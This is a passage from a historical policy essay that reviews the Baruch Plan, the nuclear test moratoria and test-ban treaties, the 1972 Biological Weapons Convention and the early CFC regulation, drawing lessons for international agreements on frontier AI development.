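President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added the threat of sanctions against violators. On 14 June he told the UN commission that no country should be able to veto its own punishment (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so there would be no time for long debates.

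### Controls first or a ban first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with his own draft treaty. A cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico as supporting Baruch. Gromyko restated his terms two years later, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Baruch's plan and Gromyko's contained almost the same steps in opposite orders.

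| | Washington's order | Moscow's order |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the Authority, which surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | A treaty bans making, keeping or using atomic weapons |
| Next | The Authority takes over dangerous plants in stages, with punishments for violators | Within three months, every country destroys its bombs |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Within six months, each country passes laws to punish violators, and inspection follows as a supplement |

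Each government proposed an order for inspection and disarmament that left the other more exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement then broke down, the United States would know where the Soviet uranium and laboratories were. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were still working on theirs. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and inspection the basic issue (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

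Gromyko argued that control made no sense until countries had decided what it was for, and that its only possible purpose was to enforce a ban. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the bombs had to be eliminated before controls began, since a single treaty could contain both the ban and the controls and bring them into force together.

Dividing the concessions into smaller steps might have helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would gain 30 from a completed agreement, and that the side that goes first would lose 60 if the other then backed out. A government should go first only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will follow through. If they exchange concessions in ten equal steps instead, neither risks more than 6 at a time, and a one-in-six chance that the other will follow through is enough.

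In 1946 the two countries could not both make their concessions in small steps. The United States could scrap its bombs one at a time, but the Soviet Union could not reveal a secret laboratory gradually, or make its location secret again once the Americans knew it. Small steps also do not help when a government does not want the final agreement at all.

The two sides did move closer on inspection that autumn, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, whose *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, draws on documents from Stalin's files. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council. It is unclear whether those bodies could have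 acted against a country with a veto.

On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. He could use that veto in the Security Council, so the commission's vote did not settle the matter. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947". Later negotiators sought narrower agreements, beginning with limits on nuclear tests.

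### The American law

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, between Baruch's speech and the vote. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that scientists had campaigned for both civilian control of atomic energy and international cooperation. The law was better for civilian control than for cooperation.

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission. It made the commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private owners received compensation. Transferring or exporting mined uranium required a licence, except in small amounts. The commission could also demand records and send inspectors.

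An American president could have carried out the Baruch Plan without first bringing an industry under control, because the government already owned almost everything the international Authority would have taken over. No president has anything like this power over AI chips and models.

Congress also provided that a later treaty would override any conflicting part of the Act, so that the Act would not bind American negotiators. This avoids the problem in Putnam's model in which a country settles on one policy at home and then cannot accept a different one abroad. A law on frontier AI could include the same clause.

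The Act's rules on secrecy were less helpful. They barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Passing on secret data with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. The State Department's advisers had warned that delegates at the UN could not judge the American plan without some information that was still secret, much of it about peaceful uses. Other countries therefore needed this information to agree on safeguards, but the Act withheld it until safeguards existed. The commission could still publish data it considered harmless, and a treaty would have overridden the ban, but only once the treaty was in force.

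The restrictions applied even to Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to share the work, and most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the Act. The Act was supposed to keep the bomb from spreading, but it gave Britain another reason to build its own. Britain decided to do so in January 1947 and tested its bomb in 1952. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the government to give other nations some restricted data, but full cooperation with Britain resumed only in 1958.

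The Act probably made little difference to the December vote. Gromyko had made his counterproposal six weeks before Truman signed the Act. When the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused Washington in October of trying to preserve its monopoly, he was attacking the Baruch Plan, not the Act. Britain voted for the plan even though the Act had cut it off from American atomic information.

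### Whether another order could have worked

Holloway's evidence suggests that no order of steps would have worked in 1946. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway thinks Stalin took part in the negotiations partly to deny Washington any political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned work on a Soviet bomb and had known Truman would keep the American ones. This retired diplomat's memory is consistent with what both governments did, though it is not proof.

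Others think the Americans missed an opening, though they disagree about when. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the State Department report, later complained that Baruch's emphasis on punishment made Soviet acceptance even less likely. He may be right, but gentler wording seems unlikely to have persuaded Stalin to stop building a bomb.

The better case is for 1944, when Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, so that the three could discuss control while none of them had one. They refused. In *A World Destroyed* (1975), the historian Martin Sherwin treats this as a real choice and says Roosevelt preferred an Anglo-American monopoly. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him would have revealed little, while saying nothing confirmed that his allies were hiding it from him. He might still have wanted a bomb, but he had not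 yet begun a crash programme to build one.

By the end of 1946 it was much too late. On 25 December, five days before the UN commission voted, Soviet physicists started their first reactor, which used carbon.

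## Nuclear test moratoria and test-ban treaties, 1958 to 1999

After the Baruch Plan failed, American and Soviet diplomats spent years on a smaller goal, an end to nuclear tests. A country that can't test has trouble developing new kinds of bomb, so a test ban would slow the arms race without requiring any country to give up weapons. The nuclear powers stopped testing before they had a treaty in 1958 and again in the early 1990s. Between those two pauses, three of them signed a treaty that did not include China.

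### Three governments stop

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests from 1953 to 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). One American test in 1954 was almost twice as powerful as expected and dropped radioactive fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. As public alarm grew, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that further tests would isolate the United States. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep testing to stay ahead.

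In March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop testing if the West did too. President Eisenhower first agreed to a conference in Geneva, where scientists from both sides studied how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of those underground down to five kilotons. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The negotiations were to open on 31 October.

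The pause was conditional, and the Americans were comfortable with it because a panel of scientists had told the White House that the United States should lead in nearly every weight class of bomb by the end of the year. Britain joined only in exchange for American information on weapon design.

All three countries hurried to finish tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after it. Eisenhower wrote in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this freed the United States from its offer, but that the country would still refrain from testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped. If he had resumed testing as soon as the Soviet Union broke his condition, the moratorium would have ended in its second week.

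Eisenhower could halt testing in 1958 without a law or a pact among companies because the weapons laboratories worked for the Atomic Energy Commission. Their scientists could still resist. Edward Teller, who directed the laboratory at Livermore, argued that the Soviets could cheat by muffling underground explosions. But the government he was arguing with funded his laboratory and continued to fund it. Senator William Fulbright, whose remarks are in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), told the Senate that the laboratories' staffs grew during the moratorium. Private AI developers have no such backing, so we can infer little about how they would behave from the ease of the 1958 halt.

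### The French tests and the Soviet return

The moratorium was a set of separate promises by each government rather than a single agreement, and the terms of those promises came to differ. The United States and Britain extended theirs to the end of 1959. Papers Past's *Atom Tests* records that in August of that year the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did. On 29 December Eisenhower let the American promise lapse. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to test again, though it would give notice first.

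In February 1960, France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara. France had not promised to refrain from testing, and no other country had promised this on its behalf. But France was a Western power, and Moscow warned that French tests might force the Soviet Union to resume its own. The AI campaigners' condition that "every other major lab" must pause has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify which labs count as major or what happens if a lab outside the agreement continues.

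The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. France had tested four times by then, which gave Moscow a grievance but probably not its main reason. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), written within a week, attributes the decision to work on missile defences, pressure from the Soviet military and the crisis over Berlin, and doesn't mention France. It dates the decision to late July, when preparations at the test sites had already been going on for many months.

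Kennedy ordered underground tests four days after the first Soviet explosion, and the Americans carried one out on 15 September. Their atmospheric tests began the following April. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The moratorium lasted 34 months and ended without a treaty. It kept a great deal of fallout out of the air during that time, although some tests were only postponed. It also gave a head start to the side that prepared in secret. The United States would find similar preparations harder to detect during a pause on AI training, because they would not require digging test shafts.

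### The argument about earthquakes

The negotiators came close to a treaty during the moratorium. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all but small underground tests and to suspend the small ones temporarily. They still had to settle how long that suspension would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended any chance of settling these points at that month's summit.

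Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* recounts that the scientists at Geneva had based their estimate for underground tests largely on one American test. When new American tests in October 1958 seemed to show that the problem was much worse, the United States said so publicly, and the Soviet delegates refused to reopen the question. They were right to doubt the new figures, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The analysts' work was so secret that the error took several years to come out.

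A simple calculation shows why the number of earthquakes mattered. Suppose there are 100 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. With 20 inspections, the figure Washington used in the early 1960s, they would have a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one test. With three, the usual Soviet figure, the chance would be 14 percent. If there were only 25 suspicious tremors, still including five tests, three inspections would give them a 50 percent chance. Intelligence about where to look would improve the odds further.

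Better seismic figures might therefore have brought the two sides closer, and the American demand did fall, first to between eight and ten inspections and then, privately, to as few as five. But better figures might not have been enough, because they could not address Khrushchev's concern about what inspectors would see. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

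### Why Khrushchev took the smaller treaty

A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water avoided the problem, because each side could watch for such tests from outside the other's territory. The Americans had suggested such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev had always insisted on banning all tests.

In the spring of 1963 Khrushchev accepted an American and British proposal to send senior envoys to Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in his *American University Commencement* (1963) speech. He also pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", but said this pledge was no substitute for a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev said on 2 July that a limited ban was feasible because it would need no inspections. Talks opened on 15 July, the negotiators finished the text on 25 July,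 and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

Kennedy's restraint probably deserves only a small part of the credit for the treaty. Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before the speech, and the terms he accepted had been on offer for four years. The pledge also required little sacrifice, since the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November. Still, the speech seems to have improved the mood, since Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt. Better seismic detection deserves even less credit, because the treaty exempted the tests that seismologists argued about.

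The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better explanation. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, writes that it led Kennedy to push harder for a ban, and Fulbright thought it had sobered the Soviet leaders too. Fulbright also gave other Soviet motives: the quarrel with China, the wish to spend more on consumer goods, and a belief that the tests of 1961 and 1962 had brought rough technical parity with the United States. He admitted that the last was speculation. If he was right about it, this is evidence against the idea that restraint leads to treaties, because what the Soviet Union learned by breaking the moratorium helped make it more willing to sign.

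The Soviets signed the 1963 test-ban treaty when the American military chiefs still considered the United States clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war. This counts against the historian Niall Ferguson's claim, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), that arms limits had to wait until the 1970s because the Soviets would not discuss them until they had caught up in strategic forces. The Soviets may, however, have caught up in the technology that the treaty limited. By the same logic, China might accept limits on AI models once its own were close to the American ones, even if it had far fewer chips.

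### What the Senate's consent cost

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he was unlikely to get it if the Joint Chiefs of Staff testified against him. In June they had opposed a ban on all tests unless it allowed small ones and provided for inspections on the spot. On 12 August, in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they supported the limited treaty on the understanding that the government would adopt four safeguards:

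- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The chiefs justified the third safeguard by warning that the Soviets might abruptly leave the treaty and begin a large series of tests, much as they had when they ended the moratorium. In a letter on 10 September, Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on all four safeguards. According to Medalia, these assurances were instrumental in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader. The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than Kennedy needed.

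The domestic bargain thus came after the international one. Kennedy widened the range of agreements that could win approval at home by promising to continue much of what a test ban was supposed to stop. The government followed through on these safeguards, and in 1971 a Pentagon official credited underground tests with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made the arms race easier by making underground tests routine.

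An AI treaty could have the same result. If Washington and Beijing limited the release of powerful models but not their training, the public might see fewer accidents and lose interest while the labs kept training them in private. The treaty would still have some value. Ending the fallout from nuclear tests was a substantial benefit, since fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 Americans, according to a tentative estimate that Burr and Montford cite.

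The treaty also survived breaches. Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive debris, but both superpowers avoided accusing each other in public, under what the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) calls a "gentlemen's agreement". A little tolerance kept the treaty going, as it had kept the moratorium going in November 1958.

### China outside the treaty

China was one of the main reasons Kennedy wanted a test ban. His advisers hoped that a treaty would put more pressure on Beijing to give up its bomb program, or at least isolate it. Some considered going further. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) documents American plans for air attacks on Chinese nuclear sites and repeated attempts to interest Moscow in joint action. When Harriman raised the subject in July 1963, Khrushchev replied that the Chinese would be "more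 restrained" once they had the bomb.

Beijing denounced the treaty as "a dirty fraud", according to Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets*, and Khrushchev predicted that China would not have nuclear weapons for a long time. China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, 14 months after the signing. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used uranium.

The treaty therefore failed to stop China, though probably no treaty would have succeeded. Mao had decided in 1955 to build a bomb, and a senior CIA official had warned in 1962 that Moscow was unlikely to gain the leverage to change his mind. Insisting that China sign would most likely have meant no treaty. In the short run, China's exclusion even helped Kennedy at home, because the Joint Chiefs thought that a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing would make up for the treaty's technical disadvantages. Testing outside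 the treaty did produce more fallout. China held another 22 tests in the atmosphere through 1980, and France, which also refused to sign, held 50 in the South Pacific. Even so, the two countries' 73 tests were fewer than a third of the number that the three signatories had carried out from 1953 to 1958.

The 1963 test ban supports an AI deal between Washington and Beijing that doesn't wait for everyone else. The treaty left out China but included the Soviet Union, America's chief rival. China was then a poor country without a bomb, and nothing it could test in the next few years would threaten either superpower's lead. In AI, China is the chief rival, and the counterpart to the China of 1963 would be a country with a promising programme some years behind. People who want to leave China until later in AI could cite the treaty as a success, but a pause among American labs that left China out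 would be closer to a test ban without the Soviet Union, which no American president proposed.

### Stopping first in the 1990s

Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally suspended Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and let American scientists bring seismic equipment near the test sites in Kazakhstan, as the encyclopedia article *Arms Control* mentions. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

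In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium, and this time Congress responded. A year later it added a nine-month halt to testing to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed. The same law barred American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton kept extending the halt while diplomats negotiated a ban on all nuclear explosions, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China signed it in September 1996. China signed 33 years after the first test-ban treaty and two months after finishing the tests it wanted.

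By then monitoring was much better. Burr and Montford say instruments had a high probability of detecting explosions above one kiloton in any environment. That made a complete ban more practical than it had been in 1963, but the end of the Cold War probably did more to stop the testing. Washington and Moscow were no longer racing to develop a new kind of warhead, as they had been in 1961, whereas the AI labs are racing now.

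To win Senate support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, Clinton copied Kennedy's method of offering safeguards. His six safeguards included support for the laboratories and readiness to resume testing if the weapons required it. In October 1999 the Senate made the safeguards binding conditions of the treaty and then rejected the treaty. Approval required 67 votes, but only 48 senators voted in favour, with 51 against and one voting present.

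Kennedy's first safeguard had let the laboratories keep testing underground. Clinton could offer no equivalent, because the new treaty banned underground tests too, and the programme of experiments and computer models meant to replace them was only six years old. Party politics also mattered. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, eight months after Clinton's impeachment trial.

The American moratorium may also have weakened the case for the treaty. A senator who voted no in 1963 risked a return to tests in the open air, while one who voted no in 1999 could expect the testing halt to continue, with the United States still free to end it. The moratorium had made the treaty easier to accept, since the country would give up nothing it was doing, but it had also made rejection less alarming. A voluntary slowdown by AI companies could have the same effect on Congress.

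The United States continued its testing halt after the vote, although its own law no longer required it to. The legal ban had stopped applying when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, much as the French tests had given Moscow an excuse to resume testing in 1960. When Medalia wrote in 2009, the United States had gone almost 17 years without a test, and neither it nor China had ratified the treaty.

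## Biological weapons: Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Less than two and a half years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning them. Of all the precedents, this one looks most like a success for acting alone first, although Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their germ weapons programme at about the time they agreed to the treaty. Nobody had the right to inspect their laboratories.

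### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the American programme had finally "reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon ended it. His officials doubted that the country needed it.

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) described the review behind his decision as the first thorough one at presidential level. National Security Council staff summarised the arguments that October. Germ weapons take time to make people ill, and nobody can be sure how far the disease will spread. A country might not know at first that it had been attacked, or by whom, so retaliation in kind would come too late to matter. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make germ weapons redundant. Germ weapons also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust,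 a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

Germ weapons were also cheap, and almost any industrial country could make them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that it was not in the United States' interest to pioneer an inexpensive way to kill on a nuclear scale, because poorer countries could copy it.

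Nixon was also under public pressure, mostly over chemical weapons. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an Army test range in Utah after a nerve gas test, and many governments objected to the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons let him answer the critics without giving up anything the Army was using. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records that he treated chemical weapons very differently.

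| Weapons | What officials thought they were good for | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Very little that nuclear weapons could not do | Give them up and dispose of the stocks |
| Lethal chemical | Deterring a Soviet chemical attack or answering it in kind | Never use them first, but keep the stocks |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Fighting in Vietnam | Keep using them |

Nixon made all these decisions on the same day, after the same review, and he gave up only the weapons his advisers valued least. This limits what we can conclude about AI from this case, because companies and governments value frontier models very highly. The nearest AI equivalent, the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, also required little sacrifice.

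Nixon also had no industry to persuade. The Army ran the programme, so he could end it by giving an order.

### From one country's decision to a treaty

The November decision did not cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things, such as the one that causes botulism. Some officials wanted to keep them because they act on the body much as chemical weapons do. On 14 February 1970 the White House gave up toxins as well. If it had kept them, the Army could have gone on growing dangerous bacteria in bulk to harvest the poison, and other governments would have had good reason to doubt that much had changed.

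Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969, and Nixon backed it in his announcement. Until then, only Canada had supported it. According to a State Department history of the negotiations, published with the convention's text, the Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. The United States replied that many countries kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable checks, so the easier ban on biological weapons should not have to wait for one on chemical weapons.

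On 30 March 1971 Moscow gave way and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the Soviets apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925 soon. The protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Soviet ambassador had hinted that American ratification would make a shift possible. So Nixon's renunciation may have helped, but Moscow seems to have been responding to the prospect of ratification. Moscow also gave up little by signing, since nobody would enforce the treaty.

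The two governments submitted identical texts that August, and the convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The Senate took until December 1974 to approve it, longer than the diplomats had taken to get from Nixon's announcement to a signed treaty. The convention required nothing of the United States that Nixon hadn't already ordered, but senators held it back because they were still arguing about whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, which Nixon had refused to give up.

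### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective purpose. They also promise not to have weapons or equipment for delivering such germs or toxins. The rule depends on the intended purpose because the same microbe can be used in a vaccine or a bomb. The convention does not ban research, and a laboratory studying defenses against anthrax may need to know how someone would attack with it.

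The convention has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the spring of 1971, Kissinger explained to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that effective inspections would be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and that the weapons were of questionable use anyway. All the agencies therefore thought the complaint procedure was adequate. Kissinger added that it was in America's interest to bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone.

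The drawback of acting first was that American officials had less reason to hold out for verification. They had already closed their own programme, so they saw any Soviet promise as a gain. A government that still had a programme to trade would have wanted proof that the other side was closing its own. Moscow would probably have refused verification anyway.

Some countries passed national laws against biological weapons before joining the convention, and others did so after. The convention requires each member to take whatever measures it needs to enforce the ban on its own territory, but Congress did not make it a crime for private citizens to develop or possess biological weapons until 1990, 15 years after the convention took effect. France passed its own law against biological weapons in June 1972 but stayed out of the convention because it considered the controls inadequate. China also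 stayed out at first, calling the convention a "sham", and both countries joined in 1984.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was small and unproductive, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed modern genetics. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces its revival to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western biology. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of germ weapons, was trying to save his programme from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that the Party would never pay for medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Many of the scientists Zilinskas interviewed agreed that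 Ovchinnikov had won over the leadership.

A secret Soviet decree in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that reported to the military. Its aim was to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the whole programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The convention made all of this illegal when it took effect in March 1975.

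In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Washington asked for an explanation but had no right to send inspectors. Even Meselson found the Soviet story plausible for some years. In 1992 he led a team there and learned that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

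By then the British and American governments knew about the programme, because the head of a Biopreparat institute had defected to Britain in 1989. Their leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

### Whether American restraint invited the cheating

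American restraint could have tempted Soviet leaders only if they believed in it, and many of the people involved did not. Every former weapons scientist Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing germ weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured the emptied American laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Senior intelligence officers probably knew the truth but had little reason to share it with the people asking for money.

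American agencies made the disbelief worse. The FBI and the Army had been feeding Moscow false information about American weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the germ weapons programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Experts have disagreed about how much harm the deception did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He also points out that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and can't show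 what leaders believed in 1971.

A better argument that restraint was dangerous is that a secret weapon is more useful against an enemy who has stopped working on the same thing. Zilinskas counts surprise among the programme's attractions. On the other hand, Nixon's decision may have helped the Soviet officers who thought germ weapons were useless. If the American programme had continued, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could have pointed to a real threat instead of an invented one. On balance, the Soviet programme would probably have grown whatever Nixon did.

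The lack of inspections mattered more. Zilinskas gives six reasons for the decision, including that the programme was very likely to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes his and Leitenberg's judgement that Western intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value".

Even a few inspectors would probably have entered a site in a programme that large within a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union had 500 laboratories and plants that could do such work and used 45 of them to break the rules. Inspectors who visited five a year at random would have a 38 percent chance of entering at least one of the 45 in the first year, and about a 90 percent chance over five years. They might not have recognised it, though, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much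 like one that grows them for weapons. UN inspectors arrived in Iraq in 1991 with far wider powers than any treaty gives, and it took them four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

Moscow would not have let inspectors in either. In September 1992, after Yeltsin's admission, Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological sites. Its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. If Russia would not open its laboratories even after confessing, the choice in 1971 was almost certainly between a treaty without inspections and no treaty.

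The treaty without inspections was probably the better choice. It gave Western governments grounds to demand that the Soviet programme stop, and the United States could survive the cheating. According to Leitenberg, Soviet biological weapons could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska, and American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A secret project to build superintelligence would be far more dangerous to the country that had kept its word.

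### The protocol of 2001

In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to draft the verification rules the treaty lacked. The group's chairman produced a full text in the spring of 2001. Under this draft, governments would declare their biological defence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain other sites, including some commercial ones. Inspectors would make short visits to declared sites chosen at random, and could investigate a suspected violation at short notice.

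On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said that it would not catch cheaters and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

The drug industry objected to the second of those risks. A company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows best, and an inspector could carry a sample away on a swab. Companies also feared that a visit from weapons inspectors would look like an accusation. The industry's main American trade association would accept investigations of specific suspicions, with safeguards, but opposed routine visits. American chemical makers had by then accepted routine inspections under a separate treaty on chemical weapons. Britain and other countries had run practice inspections that suggested companies could protect their secrets, but the results did not persuade the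 drug makers.

During the talks, American negotiators had pressed for narrower visits, partly on the companies' behalf. The concessions they won made the draft less intrusive but also less likely to catch violators, and Washington then gave that weakness as a reason to reject it.

The drug companies' opposition was only one reason the protocol failed. The Pentagon and the CIA also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. U.S. officials also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls, and President George W. Bush's administration disliked many arms control treaties. Industry support probably would not have saved the draft in 2001, but it might have produced a stronger one in the 1990s, when President Clinton wanted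 an agreement.

Nixon needed nothing from private companies because the 1972 convention did not send inspectors into their buildings. The companies' consent began to matter once governments wanted inspections. An AI treaty with inspectors would raise the same difficulty from the start, since model weights and training methods are as easy to steal as a microbial strain and at least as valuable. Labs that already admit outside evaluators might find inspectors easier to accept, though inspectors sent by a rival government are more alarming than evaluators the labs have agreed to.

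In December 2001 the United States tried to end the drafting group's mandate, and the group has not met since. Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid strengthening of the convention is unlikely, and that strengthening it when the chance comes will probably require declarations, visits and inspections, much as the 2001 draft did.

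## Chemical makers and two treaties: ozone and chemical weapons

Makers of industrial chemicals accepted routine inspections for chemical weapons, although drug companies later resisted them for biological weapons. The chemical makers also helped governments write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Earlier, the American company DuPont had publicly supported international limits on gases it had sold for half a century, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 imposed them. Both treaties could work only if private companies changed what they did, so chemical makers are a closer match for AI developers than the nuclear weapons laboratories, which worked for governments.

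### The American aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that were once widely used in refrigerators, plastic foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, urged regulators to wait for better evidence and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

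Many of DuPont's customers began dropping CFCs before regulators required it. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its sprays, and other brands followed. American regulators banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress dealt first with "nonessential uses", those that already had substitutes.

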